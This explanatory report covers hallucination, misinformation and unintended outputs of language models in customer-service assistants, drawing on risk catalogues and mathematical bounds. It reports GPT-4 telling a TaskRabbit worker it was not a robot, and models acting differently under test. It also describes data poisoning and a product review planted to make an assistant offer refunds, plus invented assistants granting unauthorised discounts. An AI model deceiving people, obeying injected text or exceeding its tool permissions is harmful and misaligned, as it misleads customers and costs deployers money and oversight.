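# Hallucination, misinformation and unintended outputs of foundation models in customer-facing applications

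## What the terms mean and how a customer-facing assistant works

A foundation model is a machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many tasks. Most of those used in customer service are large language models, which take in text and produce text. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, explains that organisations offer them to the public because customers can write any query and receive a reply to that specific request. It adds that the companies running these assistants find the outputs hard to predict, and that some outputs are inaccurate or dangerous. Usually one company, the developer, trains the model, and another, the deployer, offers it to customers, often knowing little about how it was trained.

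Only some of an assistant's bad replies are hallucinations, though people tend to use the word for all of them. Others come from an outdated web page, a missing instruction or a discount tool that the model should never have had. Telling these causes apart requires knowing roughly how the assistant works.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the draw produces a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply x₁, …, xₙ to a question q is therefore a product of single steps:

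P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about returns, and the reply so far is "We accept returns within". The model might give "30" a probability of 0.6, "14" a probability of 0.2 and "60" a probability of 0.1 (invented numbers). Without other information, these probabilities reflect how shops in general write about returns. One reply in ten will then continue with "60", and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the sentence will read as smoothly as it would have with "30". No step in the loop checks the sentence against the shop's actual rule. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, treats false output as a natural result of the design, because the model approximates the statistical distribution of its training data, which sometimes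 yields accurate text and sometimes does not.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text and has absorbed many facts up to the date the training text ends. But it makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with another question, as on an exam sheet, instead of an answer.

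Post-training turns a language model into something a customer can use. The developer trains the model further on sample conversations. Then, in a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. This method shapes how the model follows instructions, what tone it takes and when it declines to answer. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific review.

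Neither stage dependably teaches a model one shop's returns policy. The policy page may have been among the billions of pages in the pretraining text, and the shop may have changed it since. So the deployer gives the model the policy when a customer asks a question.

### One question on its way through an assistant

In this invented example, a shop accepts returns within 30 days, except for sale items. A customer writes, "I bought a jacket from you three weeks ago. Can I send it back?" The customer does not mention that the jacket was a sale item.

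Assistants differ in the order of their components. *ShopEase* (2026), a framework for online-shop support, screens the query first, then identifies the customer's intent, gathers context, retrieves policy text, decides whether a human should take over, writes the response and reviews it. An error at the intent stage, such as mistaking a return for an exchange, makes every later step work on the wrong request.

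The model's input begins with the company's instructions, which the deployer writes in advance and the software places before every conversation. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of support agents at an invented bank, includes a realistic example. The agent should search the knowledge base when appropriate, and if it can handle the issue itself, it may transfer a customer who insists on a human only after the fourth request. Such instructions can contain wrong rules or omit necessary ones, sometimes because the company never wrote them down. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a developer has to work out a retailer's policy from case transcripts, emails, website captures and slide decks. A few rules are known only to the operations manager, and the documents disagree on a few others. If the jacket shop's instructions omit the sale exception, the assistant can follow them perfectly and still mislead the customer.

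In the next step, retrieval, the software turns the customer's message into a search query, searches the company's help pages and puts the best matches into the model's input. It can miss the returns page, rank it below a page about exchanges, or bring up a version that the shop replaced last year. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in a customer-service assistant in live use, using 309 past queries for which the right help entry was known. A mix of keyword search and search by meaning placed that entry among the top 50 for 97% of queries, but in first place for only 42%. A second program that re-sorted the candidates raised the first-place figure to 56%, and the language model, given the best 20, chose the right entry for 81%. Swapping the model for GPT-4o changed this result by less than one percentage point. The team used these queries to find faults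 during development, so the remaining 19% is not the error rate that customers experienced.

The model then writes the reply from the instructions, the retrieved pages and the conversation. It can add information that the pages don't contain or omit information from them. Wu and colleagues' model has little opportunity to do either because it selects a help entry, asks a clarifying question or proposes a transfer. The software then fetches the reply text stored with the entry, sometimes with a summary by the model. This makes invented content rarer, but a customer can still receive an approved answer that doesn't address her question.

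The assistant needs the order record to learn that the jacket was a sale item. It gets the record through a tool, a function in the company's software that the model can call by writing a short structured command, such as one to look up an order, issue a refund or apply a discount. The software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model may name the wrong order, guess missing information after a failed call, change a record against policy, or report a refund that never went through. Designers try to prevent some of these errors through the model's instructions. The instructions in *CAPO* (2026), a method for improving such instructions, have the assistant ask the customer for clarification when a call fails or returns incomplete information. *PolicyGuide* (2026) adds a second model, which tracks the conversation through a chart of the company's workflow and authorises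 a record-changing tool only when the policy's conditions are met, although this model can also misjudge a case.

Some assistants then check the answer before anyone sees it. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes an assistant that drafts guidance for human support staff. An ordinary script checks that every quoted snippet appears word for word in the source that the draft cites. This blocks invented quotations, but it doesn't block accurate quotations from outdated pages or check the sentences around the quotations.

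Finally, the assistant may transfer the customer to a human, but it can do so too late, too readily or not at all. The instructions in *CAPO* allow the assistant to request a human agent only if no combination of tools and permitted actions can complete the task. This saves staff time but also keeps the assistant talking in cases it handles badly. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the model may propose a transfer, but fixed code determines whether it happens, based on the state of the conversation.

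The customer sees only the last message, and the same wrong sentence can come from a failure at almost any of these stages. Wu and colleagues therefore log every stage, so that reviewers can trace a failure to routing, retrieval, ranking, selection, clarification or transfer.

### Six replies to the same customer

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. What counts as support depends on the task. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the term "closed-domain hallucination" for cases where a model is told to use only a supplied text but adds information that is not in it. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any supplied text. The jacket shop has told its assistant to answer only from the help pages in its input, so if the assistant adds information that is not in those pages,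 that is a closed-domain hallucination.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. NIST uses "misinformation" only when there is no intent to deceive. A misleading message leaves the customer with a false belief, even if each sentence in it is true. An unintended output is any output that the deployer did not want, whether true or false. Abstention means declining to answer or responding "I don't know."

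Here are six replies that the customer with the jacket might get.

| Reply | Is it true? | Does the supplied page support it? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We accept returns within 30 days, except for sale items. Your jacket was a sale item, so you cannot return it." | Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
| "You have 60 days to return it." | No | No | Closed-domain hallucination, and misinformation |
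| "You can return any item within 45 days." | No longer | Yes, an outdated page | Misinformation without hallucination |
| "We accept returns within 30 days, and you bought the jacket three weeks ago." | Yes | Yes | Misleading message |
| "I am not sure, let me connect you to a colleague." | It makes no claim about returns | Not applicable | Abstention |
| "You cannot return it, but I have taken 20% off your next order." | Yes, if the discount went through | The refusal, yes; the discount, no | Unintended output |

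The 60-day reply is a clear example of a closed-domain hallucination, because the page in the model's input listed 30 days. If the shop had supplied no page, the same reply would have been an open-domain hallucination.

The 45-day reply does the customer the same harm, since she posts the jacket and the shop sends it back, but here the model added nothing. The shop used to take back any item within 45 days, someone left the old page in the search index, and the reply repeats exactly what retrieval found there. The reply is faithful to the supplied text, so it is not a closed-domain hallucination, and because it relies on supplied text, it is not an open-domain one either. It is still misinformation because it is false. A more capable model with only that page to work from would most likely give the same reply, so the remedy is to take down the page. The case would be less clear if retrieval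 had found both the old page and the current one, because the model would then have had the right answer and not used it.

Every sentence in the fourth reply is true. The shop does accept returns within 30 days, and the customer did buy the jacket three weeks ago, but she will wrongly conclude that she can return it. A checker that compares each sentence with the policy page will pass the reply, because the fault is an omission. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, from an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, says that hallucinations are a major source of misinformation and that incomplete information is another. If the shop had told its assistant to leave out the exception in order to sell more sale items, the same words would be disinformation, because the shop would have intended to mislead customers.

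Abstention can also make a customer wait unnecessarily. If the returns page was in the model's input, a member of staff has to tell her what the assistant could have told her at once. If no page covers the question, abstaining is the best of the six replies. How often an assistant should abstain depends on its calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A deployer of such a model could transfer every customer whose answer has a confidence below, say, 90%, and expect at least nine in ten of the remaining answers to be right. With an overconfident model, the same threshold lets through many more wrong answers. Confidence can be a probability that the software reads from the model or a phrase in the reply such as "I am fairly sure", and the two may not agree.

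The discount is a different sort of failure. If the model used a discount tool to give the customer 20% off, the sentence reporting the discount is true, but the shop has lost money that nobody there agreed to give away. If the model called no tool, the sentence is false and the reply also contains a hallucination. "Unintended output" is the broadest of these terms. It also covers insults and recommendations of a competitor, as well as the 60-day, 45-day and incomplete replies if the shop did not want them.

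### Where usage is disputed

Researchers use these terms in different ways. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged model outputs for hallucinations. They found that definitions, terminology and methods varied substantially.

Some people object to the term "hallucination". NIST prefers "confabulation", which it also applies to outputs that diverge from the input or contradict what the system said earlier in the same conversation. It notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. *Confabulation* (2024) lists the arguments for the newer term: it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, it is more considerate of people with mental disorders, and it avoids the suggestion of malice that "fabrication" might carry. The same paper acknowledges that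 "confabulation" is also an analogy from psychiatry, with equally human associations. In a survey cited in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), about 40% of researchers chose "fabrication".

A more consequential disagreement is over what an output should be compared with. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, defines a hallucination as any credible-looking output that is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context. By that definition the 45-day reply is a hallucination after all. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that this merges two problems. They argue that factuality is agreement with the world, which has to be judged against an authoritative source outside the model, while hallucination is disagreement with the model's training data or input. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names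 Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false after the 2024 Paris Games, but it is not a hallucination. Conversely, if a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true of the world.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. The distinction helps a deployer see who has to fix an error, whether that is whoever maintains the help pages or the model's supplier. It is harder to apply when a model answers from its training alone, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it.

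Authors also differ on whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues reserve the term for confident errors and classify expressed uncertainty separately. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tested 17 models with requests for impossible code, counts a reply as a hallucination even if it warns that something is wrong before complying. Such hedged replies made up 4% of the hallucinations of the two oldest models in that study, and 29% of those of the three models that hallucinated least. The choice of definition therefore affects comparisons between models, since excluding hedged replies would cut the rates of those three by more than a quarter but barely change the rates of the two oldest.

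## The failures listed in the 2021 Stanford report and the 2023 GPT-4 report

More than a hundred researchers at Stanford University catalogued what large pretrained models could do and how they could fail in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They chose the name "foundation model" because such a model is unfinished and other people build on it. In 2023, OpenAI listed the risks of one such model, GPT-4, in a technical report and an attached safety document called a "system card". Both lists rest mainly on expert judgement, though OpenAI also ran tests. Developers have since replaced the models concerned, so the numbers are out of date, but most of the failures can still happen.

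### How products inherit a model's flaws

Bommasani and colleagues build their argument on two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training, without a programmer having specified it. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor GPT-2, could take on a new task from a plain description in its input, which its developers had neither trained it to do nor expected. Every assistant that follows a company's written instructions depends on this ability. But nobody can look up in the code what the model will do with a given instruction, and small changes of wording can matter a great deal. For instance, GPT-3 became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers. A shop that has tested its assistant with one phrasing of a question therefore can't be sure how it will respond to other phrasings.

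Homogenization means that more and more applications use the same methods, and eventually the same models. By 2021, almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a few models. Adapting a model usually takes little work compared with training it, so most of its behaviour remains, including flaws that nobody has noticed.

Suppose a shop, an airline and a bank all build on a model that tends to leave out exceptions when it summarises a policy. All three will send customers the same kind of misleading message. Each company sees only its own complaints and may attribute them to chance. The model's developer could spot the pattern, but Bommasani and colleagues found no established way for complaints about a product to reach the developer.

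Improvements spread the same way. The 2021 Stanford report compares a foundation model to an operating system, which attracts attackers because so many programs run on it but also gets far more security work than any one program would get on its own. If the developer corrects the model's tendency to drop exceptions, all three companies benefit.

The argument applies to a model's general tendencies and to false information it learned in training, but not to the 45-day reply in the jacket example, which came from an old page in one shop's search index. No other shop would inherit that error, whichever model it used.

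### The failures on the Stanford list

The chapter on security calls a widely used model a single point of failure. It cites an experiment in which researchers found a short string of text that could make models such as GPT-2 produce a predetermined output when added to any input. An attacker who finds such a string for a foundation model may be able to use it against many of the products built on that model. Similarly, if the model memorised some of a company's private data during pretraining, any of those products might reveal it.

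In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data. This is feasible because developers collect much of their text from the web with little checking. Bommasani and colleagues imagine someone adding hateful text about a particular company to a few pages that Reddit links to. They cite one study in which a handful of malicious files led a code-completion system to suggest insecure code. In another, changing two out of three million training examples was enough for a targeted attack on a model that links images with text. Researchers carried out both attacks, so the studies show that poisoning can work but don't show that anyone has used it to mislead customers.

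Function creep is the use of a model beyond its original purpose. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, but CLIP also learned to represent facial features. Its documentation rules out facial recognition, yet people can still adapt it for that. A milder form could occur in customer service if a customer asked a pharmacy's delivery assistant about drug doses, a topic nobody had tested it on.

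CLIP also shows inconsistencies between modalities (kinds of input, such as text and images). When researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. An assistant that assesses photographs of damaged goods could make the same mistake if the goods had a misleading label.

The chapter on robustness covers models used in conditions unlike those in their training data. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. If most training pictures of cows show grass, a model may rely on the grass and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Bommasani and colleagues note that making models larger does not automatically solve this problem. Varied training data can help by supplying counterexamples, but it can also introduce new biases.

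Facts that change over time are a related problem. The 2021 Stanford report said that existing language models could not handle changes in the world without retraining. That is true of a model on its own, but deployers can now use retrieval to give it newer information. This works if the retrieved page is current and the model relies on it rather than on what it learned in training.

The chapter on misuse covers people who use a model for its intended purpose, writing text, to cause harm. Its main example is political disinformation, and its main argument is that a model would make each additional article much cheaper to produce. A 2017 influence operation run from Russia and aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million, and a later campaign paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. For a customer-facing assistant, the more likely danger is indirect. Someone could post large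 numbers of fake product reviews online, and a shopping assistant that searches the web could then repeat them.

The 2021 Stanford report says little about false statements made without ill intent, which are the main concern for most deployers. None of its 26 sections on capabilities, applications, technology and society is devoted to them, though three mention them briefly. The section on AI safety notes that developers train a language model to predict text "regardless of veracity", while users may want only true or helpful answers. The section on interpretability warns that models are very good at producing fluent, plausible text "without any grounding in truth", so a model's explanation of its own answer may be just as unreliable. The section on misuse mentions that GPT-3 may make mistakes, but only to point out that a propagandist could hire a few editors to fix them. The report therefore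 outlines the cause of hallucination but does not discuss customers who believe a false answer.

### How OpenAI examined GPT-4

By 2023 hallucination stood first on OpenAI's list. The system card covers twelve areas:

- hallucinations
- harmful content
- harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, such as stereotypes or worse answers in some languages
- disinformation and influence operations
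- the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky emergent behaviours, such as seeking resources or making long-term plans
- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration, meaning a race between developers that erodes safety standards
- overreliance

OpenAI acknowledges that these overlap.

Some of the areas that seem unrelated to shops also affect them. Under economic impacts, OpenAI points out that GPT-4 gives only one answer when asked for the best bagel place in New York if random sampling of tokens is turned off. A newspaper's list would have spread customers over several places. Under interactions with other systems, OpenAI warns that banks relying on the same model may all make the same mistake at once, which is another example of homogenization.

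The 2023 GPT-4 report includes, under risky emergent behaviours, a false statement that the model made to a member of the public. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that tested early versions, had GPT-4 ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that it had a vision impairment. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The false statement helped to complete the task and did not result from a gap in knowledge.

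OpenAI tested GPT-4 in two ways. From August 2022, it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as fairness, cybersecurity, chemistry, law and healthcare to try to provoke bad outputs, a practice known as red teaming. It used their findings to choose what to fix, then tested again. In internal tests, it also gave the model prompts designed to elicit hate speech, advice on self-harm or illegal advice, and had software and people classify the replies.

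OpenAI measured hallucinations separately. For open-domain hallucinations, it collected real outputs flagged as not factual, worked out correct versions where it could, and compared the models' answers with these. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5. For closed-domain hallucinations, where the model must keep to a supplied text, the gain was 29 points. Both figures are differences between scores, so a 19-point gain could be a rise from 40% to 59% or from 80% to 99%, which would mean very different things to a shop using the model.

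The way OpenAI built these tests also limits which errors they can detect. People flag the errors they notice, so a collection of flagged outputs will contain few convincing errors. For closed-domain hallucinations, GPT-4 did part of the grading and had also helped to produce its own training data. It answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked again, for up to five rounds. OpenAI then used the pairs of original and corrected answers to train the model that scores replies. If GPT-4 overlooked some type of unsupported claim, neither the training nor the automatic grading would catch it. OpenAI also had people evaluate the answers, which reduces this problem, but it does not report how often their judgments matched GPT-4's.

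On TruthfulQA, a public test made of questions that invite popular misconceptions, OpenAI's measures against hallucination raised accuracy from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. Most of the gain came from post-training, as the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. These figures apply only to questions of this kind, and newer benchmarks are needed to measure current accuracy.

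Insults and abuse fell more sharply. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web that a model has to continue, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Customers rarely start a conversation with such fragments, so these rates don't predict how often a shop's assistant would insult someone. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that OpenAI disallows.

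GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training. OpenAI used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, to compare the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was right. The two matched closely before post-training but not after it. So the stage that made GPT-4 more truthful on TruthfulQA also made its probabilities a poorer guide to when it was wrong. This matters to deployers who use a confidence threshold to decide when to transfer customers, because customers use the post-trained model. However, the test measured the model's confidence in four given answers, and its confidence in sentences it writes itself may be calibrated differently.

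### Why a more truthful model could do more harm

OpenAI argues that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. Users test a model on subjects they know, find that it is right, and come to trust it on subjects they don't know. The jacket customer sees that the assistant has her order date and size right, but she can't judge what it tells her about returns in the same way.

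A small calculation shows when this happens. Let e be the share of questions that the assistant answers wrongly, and u the share of those wrong answers that customers accept without checking. The share of questions that end in an undetected error is then e × u. Say that an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and wary customers accept 30% of its errors, so that 3% of questions end in an undetected error. A better model is wrong only 4% of the time, but customers have learned to trust it and accept 90% of its errors. The result is 3.6%, slightly worse than before. (All these numbers are invented.)

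The effect has a limit, because u cannot exceed 100%. If customers already accept 80% of wrong answers, u can grow by at most a quarter, so any model that cuts errors by more than a fifth will leave fewer undetected errors. OpenAI's argument is therefore most convincing where people start out suspicious, and weaker for questions that few customers would check anyway, such as when a parcel will arrive.

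OpenAI gives no measurements to support this reasoning. It does report that, in some early studies, cautious wording seemed to increase overreliance because users came to trust a model that sounded careful. OpenAI advises companies that build on GPT-4 to tell users about the system's limits, encourage them to evaluate its answers critically, and avoid implying that it is human.

### What the listed failures could look like to a customer

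The messages in this table are invented. Disinformation is on both lists and appears once.

| Failure | List | Possible message to a customer | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Stanford | "You can return it at any post office." | Several shops' assistants give this false answer because they share a model |
| Data poisoning | Stanford | "The maker has recalled that jacket." | Someone planted the claim in the training data |
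| Function creep | Stanford | "From your photo, you have returned items here before." | A shop uses an image model to recognise faces |
| Inconsistent modalities | Stanford | "Your photo shows a leather jacket." | The jacket is nylon, but a label in the photo reads "leather" |
| Spurious correlation | Stanford | "This jacket is waterproof." | Most jackets with similar descriptions in the training data were |
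| Facts that change over time | Stanford | "Delivery costs £4." | The price rose after training |
| Disinformation | Both | "Hundreds of buyers call it our warmest jacket." | A seller used a model to write fake reviews |
| Hallucination | GPT-4 | "You have 60 days to return it." | The model added a figure that no page contains |
| Harmful content | GPT-4 | An insult in reply to a complaint | A customer provoked the model |
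| Unequal quality of service | GPT-4 | A reply in Latvian without the sale exception | The model works better in English |
| Weapons | GPT-4 | Advice on making a toxic gas from cleaning products | The model answered a dangerous request |
| Privacy | GPT-4 | "That phone number belongs to a woman in New Jersey." | The model pieced together personal information |
| Cybersecurity | GPT-4 | "Your account is locked. Confirm your password here." | A fraudster used a model to imitate the shop |
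| Risky emergent behaviour | GPT-4 | "No, I'm not a robot." | The false answer helped to complete a task |
| Interactions with other systems | GPT-4 | "I have ordered the jacket for you." | The customer asked only for the price, but the model could also use a purchasing tool |
| Economic impacts | GPT-4 | "The best jacket is this one." | Every customer gets the same recommendation |
| Acceleration | GPT-4 | No message of its own | A developer in a hurry skips tests, which makes other failures likelier |
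| Overreliance | GPT-4 | "You have 60 days", in a confident tone | The customer doesn't check |

### What an expert list leaves out

A business cannot learn from either report which failures in the table to expect every day and which never to expect. Bommasani and colleagues explain that they could not know this because the public record consisted mostly of research, while companies ran their products under private rules on private data. OpenAI had the data, but the percentages in its GPT-4 report come from test prompts.

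The examples in the system card are also a poor guide to how often GPT-4 fails. OpenAI says it "cherry picked" them to illustrate particular concerns. Many come from an early version of GPT-4 with few safety measures, because that version showed the risks more clearly. The released version usually behaved better. OpenAI's hallucination tests are internal, so outsiders cannot rerun them or see whether any of the questions resemble what customers ask. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and the details of its training data, citing competition and safety.

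The choice of testers influenced the list. OpenAI says its experts tended to have higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its approach probably favoured risks that already concern academics and AI companies. The professions it names do not include customer service. The system card also does not cover GPT-4's image capabilities or versions fine-tuned by other companies, so a deployer who used either could not rely on its findings.

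### Later official catalogues

In 2024 NIST also listed twelve risks, most of which match OpenAI's. It calls hallucination "confabulation" and adds invented reasoning and citations, which can lead people to trust a wrong answer. It widens overreliance into a category called human-AI configuration, which also covers the opposite error of rejecting a useful system. A new category, value chain and component integration, covers third-party data, models and software that the company using them cannot vet, which is the situation most deployers are in.

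NIST also describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an assistant is likely to retrieve. For example, a product review on the shop's own site could contain a line telling the assistant to offer a refund. Retrieval and tools made this failure possible, and the Stanford list largely predates them. NIST's twelve risks do not include acceleration, which is consistent with its decision to leave out speculative risks. NIST adds nothing to the earlier reports on how often failures occur, and it considers the scale and impact of confabulation difficult to estimate.

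The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious of the later catalogues. Bommasani was among its writers, and over 100 experts gave guidance, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places reliability under malfunctions. Unlike the older lists, it leaves bias, privacy and copyright to other assessments in order to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states that hallucinations have become less common. A UN scientific panel (2026) published a preliminary assessment in July and plans a full one for 2027.

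Two of the additions by Bengio and colleagues matter most for deployers. The first is that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, and can behave differently in each, so tests like OpenAI's in 2023 are less informative about what customers will see. The second is a way of judging how much damage a failure could do, based on the importance of the processes a system touches, the channels through which it can act and the actions it is allowed to take. Bengio and colleagues cite a customer-service chatbot as having few opportunities for the gravest harms, because it lacks access to cloud computing infrastructure. By the same reasoning, the jacket shop takes on more risk when it gives its assistant a refund tool, even if the model makes no more errors than before.

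## Mathematical results on why language models make false statements

Since 2023, several groups have tried to prove why a model that has learned from accurate text would still produce false statements. The expert lists and OpenAI's tests don't explain this. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, including future ones, so it doesn't go out of date the way a test score does. But it doesn't apply where those assumptions fail, and a company assistant that answers from help pages breaks several of them.

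### Calibrated models and facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. Their main example is who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the publication date of *The Shining* as another example. The part number of a jacket's replacement zip is also arbitrary. But a model that has learned to multiply can compute the price of three jackets at £40 each. Kalai and Vempala call facts like this price systematic and see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on them.

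Their setting is deliberately favourable to the model. Each training document contains no errors and at most one arbitrary fact, the world never changes, and the model writes statements without a prompt. They also assume that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that the training text gives no hint about which statements missing from it are true.

Calibration here refers to how often a model produces a statement, rather than the usual meaning of how often its answers are right. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a probability of one in a million each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in the kind of text it learned from. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text.

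A calibrated model has to hallucinate. However long its training text is, more text from the same source would contain new facts, so the model must assign some probability to statements that are not in its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and because the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, almost all of that probability goes to false statements.

The amount to reserve comes from a statistical estimate by Good and Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Kalai and Vempala apply this to facts and prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

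hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. To get the share, one counts the facts that appear exactly once and divides by n. The last two terms are tiny for a large training text and for facts that one can get wrong in very many ways.

Despite the paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated, which fits the loss of calibration that OpenAI saw in GPT-4. They note that their result does not explain invented references, a notorious failure of early chatbots. Most articles are mentioned many times on the web, in other papers' references and on their authors' pages, so few are facts that appear only once in the training data.

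Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the trade-off by deliberately making models less calibrated, concentrating probability on well-learned facts. The models hallucinated less. However, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that, under similar assumptions, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training text will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that more training data alone cannot prevent this. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid the problem, but it could not help customers with new questions.

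### From writing statements to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other kinds of error and to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". Its central idea is that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that could not tell true part numbers from false ones could not reliably write true ones either.

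To make this exact, they take all plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test. Half of its items come from the training text and are therefore valid, and the other half are random picks from E. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as the judge: an item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. For every model,

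error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is how often it mislabels an item in the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the difference between the share of the training text above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The factor of 2 in the bound comes from adding two kinds of mistake. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the false statements. Together, these make up more than a tenth of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its output also consists of low-probability statements. Little of that output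 can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest is false. About a fifth of the model's output is therefore wrong, while the classifier's misclassification rate is only a tenth, because false and valid statements each make up half of the test.

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Pretraining should also leave δ small. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down could improve the model's predictions, and training would normally find such a simple improvement.

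The bound links hallucination to anything that makes statements hard to judge, including missing knowledge and an unsuitable model. In the 1980s, many language models predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. Kalai and colleagues show that it must be wrong at least half the time if both cases are equally common. In a more recent example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gave the correct answer, 1. Retrieving more documents would not have helped DeepSeek-V3. Errors in the training text, and questions unlike anything in it, can raise the error rate further.

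### An example with part numbers

Suppose that every jacket in the world has a replacement zip with a random four-digit part number. A model's pretraining text contains 100 million statements of the form "the zip for this jacket is number 4817", and 20 million of them concern jackets that the text mentions only once. (All these numbers are invented.) For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

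error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements about jackets that appear once, which is 0.2. For each jacket there are 9,999 wrong part numbers, so 2/|E| is 0.0002. N is the number of statements, 100 million, which makes the next term 0.0146. The result is

error rate ≥ 0.2 − 0.0002 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.185 − δ

A perfectly calibrated model, with δ = 0, therefore gives a wrong part number at least 18.5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate here is close to this lower bound, at most 20.1%. It memorises every part number in the text and picks a random one for any other jacket. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as that answer appears in the text and guesses the rest of the time.

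The model's errors concern jackets that the text never mentions. It may have memorised all 20 million rare jackets, which only serve to estimate how often unmentioned jackets will come up. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that the missing part numbers had no influence on the model. It is as if someone chose them after training, so on average the judge does no better on them than a coin toss. If 20% of questions concern unmentioned jackets, the coin toss produces a misclassification rate of 10%, and doubling that gives 20%.

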